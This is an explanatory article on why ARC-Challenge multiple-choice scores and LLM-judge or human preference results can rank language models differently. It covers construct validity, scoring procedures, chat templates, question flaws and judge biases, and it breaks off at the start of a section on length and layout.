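# Why multiple-choice benchmark scores and long-form output quality can disagree when language models are compared

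## What does it mean for two tests of a language model to disagree?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers commonly compare versions of a model in two ways. A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions with listed options, and the score is the share the model answers correctly. In a preference test, a person or another model reads two written answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The two methods can rank the same versions differently. For example, readers may prefer a new version's answers even though its benchmark score stays flat or falls. The developer then has to work out whether the new version is better, worse or just different.

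The two kinds of result can be only loosely related. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) compares benchmark scores with four sets of preferences. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the average correlations ranged from about −0.05 to 0.32, with wide margins of error. A correlation of 1 means the two measures move together perfectly, and 0 means they have no consistent relation.

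### The training and the two tests

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next word more accurately. That text records the results of human thinking, including arguments, calculations and recollections of fact. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a model that improves at predicting the text also improves at modelling those results. Most of the information a model can give about minerals or friction comes from this stage.

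Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on far less data. The developer may supply good answers for the model to imitate, or let the model write its own answers and reward the better ones. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, called their base, can therefore write very differently.

The exam in this case is ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 science questions from school exams for children of roughly 8 to 13, most of them with four options. They put 2,590 into the Challenge Set because two simple programs both failed to answer them. One program searched web text for a sentence that matched an answer, and the other looked for words that tend to occur together. A typical Challenge Set question asks which property of a mineral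 you can tell by looking at it: luster, mass, weight or hardness. A model earns the point by choosing luster, whether or not it could explain the answer to a ten-year-old.

In a preference test, a person or a model picks the better of two answers without an answer key. In *DSArena* (2026), a comparison of models on data analysis, users cast 2,038 votes between pairs of reports, and the top model, Claude Opus 5, won 324 of its 366 comparisons. Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an LLM judge instead, which is a language model that compares or grades other models' answers. *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (2026) uses an LLM judge to test fine-tuning. The judge picks between an answer from a fine-tuned model and one from a model without the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning made no difference, each model should win half the time.

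What a developer rewards during fine-tuning also matters. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the finished answer, while process supervision gives feedback on its intermediate steps or segments. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) explains that for a mathematics problem, outcome supervision can mean checking the final number automatically, but process supervision needs a person to label each line of the solution.

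The difference matters because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained one model on final answers and another to imitate human worked solutions. The models' final answers were wrong at nearly the same rate, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's contained at least one bad step. These last two figures are rough because the people labelling the steps disagreed a good deal. A test that scores only final answers would have rated the models about equal.

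Process supervision began with problems that have checkable steps, but developers now also apply it to essays and reports. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model paragraph by paragraph. A second model scored each paragraph on how well it followed the outline, fitted the text before it and addressed the question. Human readers then ranked reports from three versions of the model. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.84 for the process-supervised version, 2.41 for the outcome-supervised version and 2.72 for the base model. Because a paragraph can't be marked correct the way a line of algebra can, process supervision here means rewarding what a grader considers good writing. How that should affect scores on school science questions is an open question.

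### Some vocabulary, and a driving test

Psychologists have long worried about tests that disagree, and their vocabulary applies well to language models. The driving test in Great Britain is a convenient example because it has two parts, which *Equality in the driving test* (Smith, Christmas and colleagues, 2025) describes. The theory test has 50 multiple-choice questions, of which a candidate must get 43 right, and a set of video clips in which the candidate has to spot developing hazards. The practical test is a drive of about 40 minutes with an examiner in the car.

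The licensing authority wants to know whether somebody will drive safely. Safe driving is a construct, meaning an ability or quality that a test aims to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called a construct "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct that the tester says it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply this idea to language models, treating a benchmark as a task and a scoring method that together stand in for something more abstract, such as reasoning. If the stand-in is poor, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

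A reliable test gives about the same result when you repeat it. The road test is rather unreliable. In Baughan and Sexton's *Driving Tests*, 366 candidates took it twice within a few days, and neither they nor the second examiner knew how the first attempt had gone. Only 64% got the same result both times, probably because many people book the test when they are only just good enough to pass. One serious fault means failure, and Baughan and Sexton calculate that a candidate who averages one such fault per drive will get matching results in only 53% of repeated tests, hardly better than a coin toss. Differences between examiners matter less, since two examiners in the same car agree very closely.

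A highly reliable test can still fail to measure the ability it is meant to measure. A learner driver who has memorised the rules of the road could score 48 out of 50 on a theory test every week without ever having driven. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, makes the same point about benchmarks, whose scores can be perfectly repeatable even when the questions leave out much of what they are supposed to cover. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines both reliability and validity as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing. For reliability the methods are as similar as possible, and for validity they are as different as possible. On this account, a disagreement between an exam and a preference test casts doubt on validity even if each gives steady results on its own.

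A method effect is variation in scores that comes from the form of the test and not from the construct. Smith and colleagues found that women who fail the road test are more likely than men to attribute it to nerves. If someone drives well alone but badly beside an examiner, her result partly reflects the test conditions. The line between method and construct is not always clear, though. Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, criticizes the usual definition as loose and inconsistently applied, and Campbell and Fiske concede that what counts as method depends on what the tester wants to know. Keeping calm under pressure might be part of driving safely, just as a clear layout might be part of a written answer's quality or a distraction from it.

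Driving tests provide a real example of disagreement. Women pass the theory test more often than men but pass the road test less often, by 46.5% to 49.1% in the year to March 2024. Smith and colleagues note that men have a higher risk of injury collisions when they start driving, so the theory results match this difference in safety better, even though the road test takes place on an actual road.

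Collisions are an imperfect measure too, because they also depend on how much people drive. Baughan and Sexton matched the test records of nearly 30,000 new drivers with the accidents they reported in their first six months. People who had passed with many minor faults seemed to be less safe for a given amount of driving. But they also drove less, and less often in the dark, and among men the number of faults was unrelated to the number of accidents.

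### Models A and B

In a fictional example with invented results, models A and B share a base model, but only B was fine-tuned with process supervision. An LLM judge reads both models' answers to 100 prompts, must choose one each time, and prefers B's answer on 58 of them. On ARC-Challenge, A scores 80% and B scores 79%, a difference of about a dozen of the 1,172 test questions.

So is B better than A? There are five candidate explanations for the split, and the evidence has to sort them out.

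1. Chance. Both gaps are small, and another hundred prompts or another batch of science questions might close or reverse either one. Published comparisons often leave this possibility unexamined: of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

2. The way the evaluator scored the multiple-choice answers. Somebody has to convert a model's output into a chosen option, and there are several procedures for doing it. B may know the science as well as A does and lose points in the conversion, perhaps because its training gave it a habit of laying out steps before committing to anything. This would be a method effect in the exam. Bean and colleagues give a reason to take it seriously: about a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require a particular output format, which can itself be hard for a model to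 produce.

3. A judge that rewards style. Style here means features such as length, layout, tone and confidence, which can vary while the content stays the same. B's answers may look more thorough without being so, which would be a method effect in the preference test. LLM judges can be weak on exactly this kind of decision: in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 models judging pairs of texts on subjective writing quality averaged 53.9% accuracy, barely above guessing, and the paper's diagnosis is that they fall back on surface features.

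4. A gain in a real ability that the exam does not test. Process supervision may have taught B to organise an explanation or to keep a long answer on the question. The answer options in the Challenge Set average about five words, which leaves no room for either skill to show. The human rankings that Xu and colleagues collected are at least consistent with a gain of this sort, since the judges there were people and the improvement came from training on paragraphs.

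5. A real loss of knowledge. Fine-tuning changes the parameters in which the model stores what it learned during pretraining, and B may no longer have some facts that A still has. The exam would then be picking up something true. The judge could easily miss it if few of the 100 prompts called for the lost facts, or if B's mistakes read well.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. B could explain things better than A, get some extra votes for longer answers, and have lost a little knowledge of geology. The effects can also offset each other. Suppose fine-tuning improved B's science ability enough to earn two more points on the exam, but a scoring procedure ill suited to its new habits took away three. The exam would show the same one-point drop as if B had lost a dozen answers' worth of knowledge, so a reader couldn't tell from the overall scores alone which had happened.

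They also don't show the developer which test to believe. Neither test is right by default, although the exam has an answer key and the preference test looks more like what people do with a language model. Cronbach and Meehl warned that the criterion people use to check a test may be no more valid than the test itself. In their example, Binet's early intelligence scale won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would ask what was distorting the teachers' judgment. They trusted the test that much because of decades of evidence about what else its scores correlated with. Someone who wants to trust ARC-Challenge over a judge, or the reverse, needs the same kind of evidence for the models being compared.

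Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that when two tests meant to measure the same construct don't correlate as expected, the problem may lie in either test or in how the investigator formulated the construct. Someone who asks which model is better assumes that both tests measure the same quality. If knowing school science and writing a good long answer are separate abilities, A can be ahead on one and B on the other, and both results can be correct.

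## What does an ARC-Challenge score measure, and how does the scoring change it?

ARC-Challenge consists of exam questions written for schoolchildren that two computer programs both answered incorrectly. To score a model, the evaluator must choose how to turn its output into one of the listed options, and that choice can change the score by 30 points or more.

### How two programs picked the hard questions

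The ARC questions all come from standardized tests for grades 3 to 9, and none needs a diagram. Clark and colleagues put the 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong in the Challenge Set and the other 5,197 in the Easy Set. About 41% of the questions in each set come from grade 8, so the Challenge questions aren't meant for older children than the Easy ones.

One of the programs was a search engine with a simple rule on top. It joined the question and one option into a query, ran the query against 280 gigabytes of web text, and recorded the score of the best matching sentence. After doing this for every option it chose the one with the highest score. The other program measured how strongly words go together, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

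$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The numerator is the probability that two phrases appear within ten words of each other, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the phrases were unrelated. For each option, the program averaged this quantity over all pairs of one phrase from the question and one from the option. It then chose the option with the highest average.

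Both programs correctly answered that a barometer measures air pressure. Many web pages state this, and "barometer" and "pressure" often appear together. The question went into the Easy Set, as it would have if only one program had answered correctly. Both programs got the mineral question wrong. Its answer is luster, but no web page in the collection had a sentence like "luster can be determined by looking at something", and "mineral" appears unusually often near "hardness" and "mass", which are wrong answers.

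So the filter removed questions that could be answered by a simple lookup in the web text of the time. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this only approximates difficulty. The selection guarantees that the search program scores near zero on the Challenge Set, but when they gave it a different collection, of 14 million science sentences, its score rose to about the level of guessing. The neural systems they tried in 2018 also did no better than guessing, although some reached about 60% on the Easy Set.

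### Facts, inference and reading the question

Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, tried to determine what questions in the Challenge Set require. They defined seven kinds of knowledge and nine kinds of reasoning, and more than ten annotators used these definitions to label questions. Some questions need only the definition of a term, such as what to call a worldwide rise in temperature. Another gives the power, voltage and current of an aircraft's navigation unit and requires calculating its resistance. The mineral question counts as multihop reasoning, meaning that explaining the answer to a ten-year-old would take at least two separate facts.

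The kind of reasoning a question requires also depends on what the test-taker already knows. One question is about how giant redwoods change energy from one form to another. Somebody who has read that trees turn solar energy into chemical energy only has to match the wording, while somebody who knows only that plants do this must combine it with the fact that trees are plants. It is usually hard to tell from outside which facts a language model has stored and in what form, so the same correct answer could come from recall in one model and inference in another.

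ARC questions also come without a passage. In a reading test, the passage contains the information needed to answer, so a wrong answer is fairly direct evidence of poor comprehension. In ARC, a wrong answer can mean that the model misread the question, lacked a fact it needed, or knew the fact but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Older systems failed largely because they lacked the relevant fact. When Boratko and colleagues gave a program that answers questions by reading text sentences that people had picked out as relevant, its performance rose by 42 points on the questions they tested. A language model normally takes the exam without a search step, so it has to recall the fact from its own parameters. If fine-tuning lowers a model's ARC-Challenge score, the score alone can't show whether the model lost facts, reasons less well or reads questions less carefully.

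Boratko and colleagues also describe a type they call question logic, where the question makes no sense without the answer options. An example is "Which item below is not made from a material grown in nature?", with the options a cotton shirt, a wooden chair, a plastic spoon and a grass basket. One common way of scoring ARC leaves the list of options out of the model's prompt.

### Three scoring procedures

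A language model's basic output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An evaluator can convert these probabilities into a chosen option in three main ways.

In separate-option scoring, the prompt contains the question and the word "Answer:", but no options. The evaluator adds the text of one option and reads off the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens, then starts again with the next option. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university-level mathematics questions, gives the formula for an option y that follows a question x:

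$$\mathcal{L}(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_j\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

The option has ℓ tokens, and each term is the logarithm of the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens before it. The option with the highest total is the model's answer.

This sum favours short options. Every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a long option tends to lose even if each word in it is quite predictable. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* describes the usual remedy, which is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. Evaluators can also subtract the option's log-probability after only a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". An option then scores well only if the question makes it more likely. The result has the same form as the word-association measure that Clark and colleagues used as a filter. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations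 of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) uses all three versions, which can give different results.

In letter scoring, the prompt lists every option beside a letter and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator looks at the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the largest:

$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_{c\in\{A,B,C,D\}} P(c\mid \text{question, options, “Answer:”})$$

Option length no longer matters because each option is scored as a single letter. However, the model has to connect each letter to the text beside it, and the evaluator compares only the probabilities of the four letters. If the model gives a probability of 0.95 to opening with some other word, the answer depends on how the remaining 0.05 is divided among the letters.

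In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a free-form response, and an extractor then identifies the option given in the response. The extractor can be a list of text patterns, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter, or another language model. If the extractor finds no option, the response usually counts as wrong.

### One question scored each way

The ARC question "Why can steam be used to cook food?" shows how these procedures can give different results. The correct option is that steam can transfer heat to cooler objects. The probabilities below are invented examples for a model fine-tuned for conversation, and each word counts as one token.

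If a model gives the six words of the option "Steam is a form of water" probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.9, their product is about 0.00077. The natural logarithm of that product is −7.17, an average of −1.19 per word.

| Option | Words | Sum of log-probabilities | Mean per word | Probability of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Steam does work on objects | 5 | −12.50 | −2.50 | 0.030 |
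| B. Steam is a form of water | 6 | **−7.17** | −1.19 | 0.008 |
| C. Steam can transfer heat to cooler objects (correct) | 7 | −7.70 | **−1.10** | 0.020 |
| D. Steam is able to move through small spaces | 8 | −16.00 | −2.00 | 0.002 |

The plain sum picks B, a true and common statement that doesn't answer the question. Dividing by length picks C. Letter scoring picks A, even though the four letters have a combined probability of only 0.06. The letter A has an unfair advantage because it is also an English word that could begin a sentence such as "A pot of boiling water gives off steam".

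If the model instead writes out its answer, it might explain that steam is hotter than the food and gives up heat to it, then finish with "so the third option fits best". A human reader would mark that as C and correct. A program that searches for "the answer is" followed by a letter would find no match and mark it wrong, even though the model's knowledge of steam hasn't changed.

### How ARC-Challenge became easy

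*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2023) explains that evaluators traditionally scored each option separately. The paper calls this the cloze approach, after fill-in-the-blank exercises. Over the next couple of years, several developers began putting all the options in the prompt, mostly without saying so.

In *In Case You Missed It*, Borchmann (2024) scored the same models with each option presented separately and with all the options in the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, got 64% on ARC-Challenge the first way and 93% the second. Borchmann attributes much of the difference to questions that require a comparison. If a question asks which of several animals has the greatest mass, "puppy" is a good answer when the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but a bad one when they include a horse. A model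 shown only "puppy" lacks the information to make that comparison. Borchmann estimates that 31% of Challenge questions and 21% of Easy ones are hard to answer without seeing the other options. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o classified the questions.

The change in scoring also narrowed the gap between ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge scores, by a factor of up to six for some models. Much of the Challenge Set's apparent difficulty therefore came from how it was scored.

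Developers rarely stated which procedure they had used, so Borchmann inferred it by checking which of his two measurements came closer to the published score. Some of his results, in percent:

| Model | Published score | Options apart | All options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4 | 57.4 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9 | 64.2 | 91.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.4 | 47.3 | 86.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3 | 70.7 | 91.8 |
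| DeepSeek V2 | 92.4 | 70.3 | 92.2 |

Llama's published ARC-Challenge scores rose by about 35 points between versions 2 and 3. When both versions were scored with the same procedure, the improvement was about 7 points or about 12, depending on the procedure.

The scoring method can also change which model ranks higher on ARC-Challenge, even before the results are compared with a preference test. Llama 2 70B beats Qwen 14B by 57.4% to 47.3% when each option is scored separately, but Qwen 14B wins by 86.6% to 79.6% when all the options are shown together. The leads are roughly 118 and 82 questions out of 1,172, far too many to attribute to chance. Perhaps Qwen gained more from seeing the options because its training included more exam questions with lettered options, but the scores aren't enough to establish that.

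Borchmann recommends showing the options, and for ARC that seems right, since children also see them when they take the exam. He concedes that this has drawbacks. The order of the options can affect the answer, which can't happen when the model never sees them together. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* deals with this by listing the options once in their original order and once reversed.

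Separate-option scoring is still used, partly because small pretrained models often can't answer reliably by letter. In *Models Know Models Best* (2026), one model scored 44.3% on ARC-Challenge with letter scoring and 35.5% with separate-option scoring in one setting. In another setting, the same model scored 32.5% with letters and 38.2% with separate options. On the Easy Set in that second setting, it scored 37.9% with letters and 70.0% with separate options, so letter scoring evidently missed a good deal of the science the model had learned.

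*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluation, therefore defines both procedures and warns that an ARC-Challenge score is generally uninterpretable unless the setup is stated. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an open model, follows that standard by scoring each model both ways and reporting the better result. This is sensible if the aim is to measure science knowledge, because trouble answering by letter shouldn't count against a model. However, two scores in the same column can then come from different procedures.

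The fictional models A and B scored 80% and 79%, which would suggest letter scoring if they were of the same generation as the twelve models in Borchmann's comparison. None of those twelve scored above 71% when each option was presented separately, but several scored about 80% when the options were shown together, as they are in letter scoring.

### Why fine-tuning for conversation causes trouble

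Letter scoring suits a model that continues text, because a letter is the natural next token after a list of options and "Answer:". A model fine-tuned for conversation may put more probability on starting with "Sure" or a sentence about the topic, leaving only the remaining probability for the letters.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the option letter a model rates most probable matches the answer it writes. They gave six chat-tuned models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and told them to reply with a single letter. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the most probable letter and the written answer disagreed on 51.4% of the questions, but accuracy differed by only about six points, at 41.0% for written answers and 34.9% for letter scoring. Many of the disagreements must have been between two wrong options, or have cancelled out as gains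 on some questions and losses on others. Two scoring procedures can therefore produce similar totals while disagreeing on a large share of the questions.

How often scoring by letter and scoring by written answer disagree varies a lot between models. For Mixtral 8x7B, the two methods disagreed on 9.0% of the questions, and accuracy was 65.9% by letter and 66.3% by written answer. All six models scored lower by letter, and the gap was generally largest for the models with the most disagreement.

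Stricter instructions help somewhat, but they can introduce new problems. In the same study, Wang and colleagues gave the models survey questions with a made-up example of the format, in which the sample answer was C. Under letter scoring, the largest Llama 2 model then chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to begin with a letter. Its written answers were spread much more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) also finds that written answers are more stable when details of the prompt change, and it advises against relying on the first token alone.

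Another way to score a model is to let it write a response and then extract its chosen option, but the extraction can be difficult. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025), by Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, four people read 1,000 responses from eight small models and recorded which option each response had chosen. The study then compared automatic extraction methods with those readings, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When the prompt specified an answer format, matching text patterns scored 97.9. When the prompt told the models to reason first, that score fell to 84.3, and even the best extractor, a language model trained for the task, fell from 98.4 to 89.7. The human readers still agreed with each other at 97.0.

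A developer can't avoid this by forbidding the reasoning, because reasoning improves accuracy. On science and mathematics questions from a corrected version of MMLU, average accuracy with the trained extractor was 43.6% when the format was dictated and 47.2% when the models reasoned first. Scoring with text patterns missed most of that gain. The patterns found no answer in 11.3% of the reasoned responses, compared with 0.8% in the dictated format.

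Extractors can also inflate a score. Molfese and colleagues gave the trained extractor ambiguous responses to ARC questions that endorsed no option. It returned an option anyway in 13.5% to 67.6% of cases, depending on the wording, and between 82% and 90% of those options were correct. With so many correct, the extractor must often have answered the science question itself, which credits the model under test with an answer it didn't give.

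Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 mathematics word problems once, then applied three extraction rules to the same responses. The scores ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%, depending only on the extraction rule. These problems have numerical answers instead of options, but extracting a multiple-choice answer is the same task. Verma also varied the maximum response length. The score was 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off 59% of the responses, and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

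That second result matters for process supervision. If B learned to lay out its steps and A answers briefly, a tight length limit will cut off B more often. Scoring both models with the same procedure cancels out a fault in the scoring only if both respond to the procedure in the same way, and fine-tuning can change how a model responds.

### The missing chat template

Chat-tuned models learn from conversations in a fixed layout, called the chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. If an evaluator leaves out the template, the model gets an exam question in a form that was rare in its fine-tuning data.

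Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found an extreme case while checking whether their training method had damaged a model's general abilities. They scored Gemma4-E2B-it, a small chat-tuned model from Google, on MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the options, with no chat template. It scored 29.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After they trained the model further on plain text, it scored 52.8%.

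The extra text can hardly have taught the model 57 subjects, since it was largely short statements and questions about facts that change over time, such as which football club somebody played for in 1974. Two different software packages gave almost the same low score for the original model, which makes a bug unlikely. Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that the original score was low because a chat-tuned model was treated as a plain text predictor, and that training on plain text restored its ability to predict such text. They dropped the comparison with the original model as meaningless.

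Someone who looked only at the two scores would have reported a 24-point gain in general knowledge. The same mechanism can also lower a score. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model for conversation and rescores it without the template may see a drop and conclude that the model has lost knowledge.

Adding the chat template doesn't guarantee a good result under letter scoring, because the model can still open its reply with a sentence instead of a letter. A chat-tuned model's score is more trustworthy when the evaluation uses the template, leaves room for a complete answer, and has people check a sample of the extracted answers.

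### Flawed questions and a low ceiling

Some of the problems come from the questions themselves. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks, including ARC. They looked for questions that appear online, which a model could have memorised in training, and for options that reveal the answer even without the question. They also checked each question against 19 rules educators use for writing exams.

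Ten models averaged 90% on the ARC questions that the audit found online and 87% on the rest. They averaged 86% on questions that broke at least two writing rules and 89% on the others. Memorisation may not fully explain the first difference, since easy questions could be more likely to end up on study websites. The detectors also make mistakes, and the one for online questions agreed with human checkers only 71% of the time. Still, these three-point differences are larger than the gap between A and B.

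Flaws can also affect rankings. Across all 12 benchmarks combined, leaving out the questions with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Leaving out questions that appear online, or those with giveaway options, did not change the order of the ten models. ARC did fairly well in the audit because it is built from real exams, and such benchmarks had far fewer writing errors than those written by crowdworkers or generated by models. But real exam questions were more likely to be online.

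A bigger limitation is that ARC-Challenge has become too easy for current models. In Borchmann's 2024 measurements, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and DeepSeek V2 already scored 91.3%, 91.8% and 92.2% with the options shown. About ten questions separate the lowest from the highest, and a perfect model would score only about eight points higher than the best of them. A model scoring this high can get much better at explaining science, enough for readers to notice, while its score barely changes. A and B score about 80%, so their scores still have room to differ.

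Scoring the same questions differently can give more information about a model. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies six scoring schemes from educational testing to 31 models. In one scheme, the model names the options it believes are wrong. It gets partial credit for each wrong option it rules out, but nothing if it rules out the correct one. On ARC, where the models' ordinary accuracies are close together, this scheme ranked them in a noticeably different order. In another scheme, the model keeps trying until it is right. With four options, it earns 1 point for a correct first attempt, 2/3 for the second, 1/3 for the third and 0 for the last. Combined over three benchmarks, scores from this scheme often matched the rankings from LLM Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, better than ordinary accuracy did. This is probably because the scheme rewards a model for responding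 well to correction, which users also value. It takes more compute because each question can take several turns.

### Why people still use the format

Despite these problems, developers keep using multiple choice, partly because it takes little compute. With letter scoring, the model processes each question once and generates no text, so a developer can run all 1,172 test questions after every stage of training. The scoring also needs no judge, who might favor longer or more confident answers. It uses an answer key that examiners set without knowledge of either model.

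The results are also highly repeatable. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* reports that rerunning an earlier evaluation on two other benchmarks with separate-option scoring produced the same choice on at least 99.5% of the questions compared. Human voters and LLM judges would struggle to match that. For a pretrained model that can't yet hold a conversation, there may be no practical alternative, and *OLMES* notes that tests based on written answers give less useful signals early in training.

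An evaluator can avoid most of the faults described in this section by stating the scoring procedure, showing the model the answer options, using its chat template and reading a sample of responses. Even then, ARC-Challenge does not measure writing, because a model can answer the questions without composing a sentence.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue that multiple choice is a poor default because it tests whether a model can validate an answer, which users rarely ask for. They estimate that only about 7% of the requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations were for evaluating or comparing things, and nearly all the others asked for free text. Yet 79% of the tasks on one popular leaderboard were multiple choice. Balepur et al. accept that the format works for comprehension and for checking objective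 facts, and they propose two changes that keep most of its simplicity.

The first is to remove the options and have the model give a short answer, which a grader compares with the key. The model would then have to recall the answer instead of recognizing it, though this can't work for questions like the one about the plastic spoon. The second is to keep the options and have the model explain its choice. In their example, a model asked what heat, light and sound are forms of picks "fuel", then correctly explains that all three are forms of energy. An ordinary score would record only the wrong letter. A grader who read the explanation could see that the model knew the science and give it partial credit, but somebody would first have to decide what makes an explanation good.

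## What does a preference test reward?

A preference test has no answer key, so its result depends on whatever leads a judge to pick one answer over another. A correct and clear explanation helps, as do length, bold text and a confident tone. Researchers have measured several of these effects, and some are large enough to produce model B's 58% win rate even if B's answers contain no content that A's lack.

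### How a comparison works

A preference test starts with prompts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two popular sources. MT-bench is a fixed set of 80 questions with follow-ups, in categories such as writing, mathematics and role play. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write their own questions. They were developed partly because people strongly preferred fine-tuned chat models to their base models, even when their exam scores barely differed.

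The judge sees the two answers side by side, without the models' names. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this setup in *RSI Arena* to compare ten models that AI agents had fine-tuned from one base model. Visitors to their site could vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and saw the names only afterwards. The organisers discarded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers, and after this and other checks they kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes. As an attention check, they also included some comparisons with one off-topic answer, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. Hiding the names matters for LLM judges too, because labels stating who wrote a text can bias their verdicts in either direction, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026).

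The win rate also depends on how the tester counts ties. Suppose a judge prefers B on 48 prompts, prefers A on 32 and calls the other 20 ties. B's win rate is 58% if each tie counts as half a win for both models, as it does in *RSI Arena*, and 60% if the tester drops the ties.

### From a win rate to a rating

Leaderboards turn votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single number r. The probability that B beats A depends only on the difference between their numbers:

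$$P(\text{B beats A})=\sigma(r_B-r_A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}$$

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its inverse converts a win probability into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. A 58% win rate means odds of 58 to 42, or about 1.38 to 1, so the log-odds are about 0.32.

Most leaderboards then rescale the numbers so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, a convention from the Elo ratings of chess players. On that scale B's lead is

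$$400\times\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{0.58}{0.42}\right)\approx 56\text{ points}$$

For comparison, a gap of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%. With only 100 prompts, B's lead is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 48% to 68%, or from 14 points behind A to 131 points ahead.

With two models, the rating only restates the win rate. It becomes useful with dozens of models, because it can use shared opponents to compare two models that were never matched directly. This works only if preferences are consistent. If judges preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no set of ratings could fit all three preferences. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cycles in the verdicts of each of four LLM judges comparing summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian.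 Where a judge had given stable verdicts on all three pairs, cycles appeared in at most 1.7% of cases, although some judges had few such cases.

### The order of the answers

Early LLM judges were very sensitive to which answer came first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed each pair of similar answers to LLM judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65.0% of the pairs, and an early version of Claude did so on only 23.8%.

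Newer measurements of position bias seem to contradict each other, but different instructions to the judges probably explain much of the difference. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges from 2024 and 2025 pairs of identical answers and found almost no lean towards either position. Those judges could declare a tie, the obvious verdict on identical texts. Zarei and colleagues made their judges choose between two summaries with nearly the same length and content, and swapping the order changed which summary they chose on 24% to 53% of the pairs. With little else to go on, the judges tended to pick the summary next to the article in the prompt. Letting them answer "equal", and having them assess each criterion before choosing, reduced the disagreements between orders by 44% to 65%.

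Human voters may be less affected by answer position. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena. The answer in the first position won 49.94% of them.

Showing the answers in random order keeps position from favoring either model, but it doesn't remove the noise. If the judge of A and B decided 40 of the 100 prompts by position alone, those would split about 20 to 20, and B would have won about 38 of the other 60, or 63%. The overall 58% would then understate how often the judge preferred B when it judged the answers themselves. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a win only if both verdicts agree.

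### Length and layout

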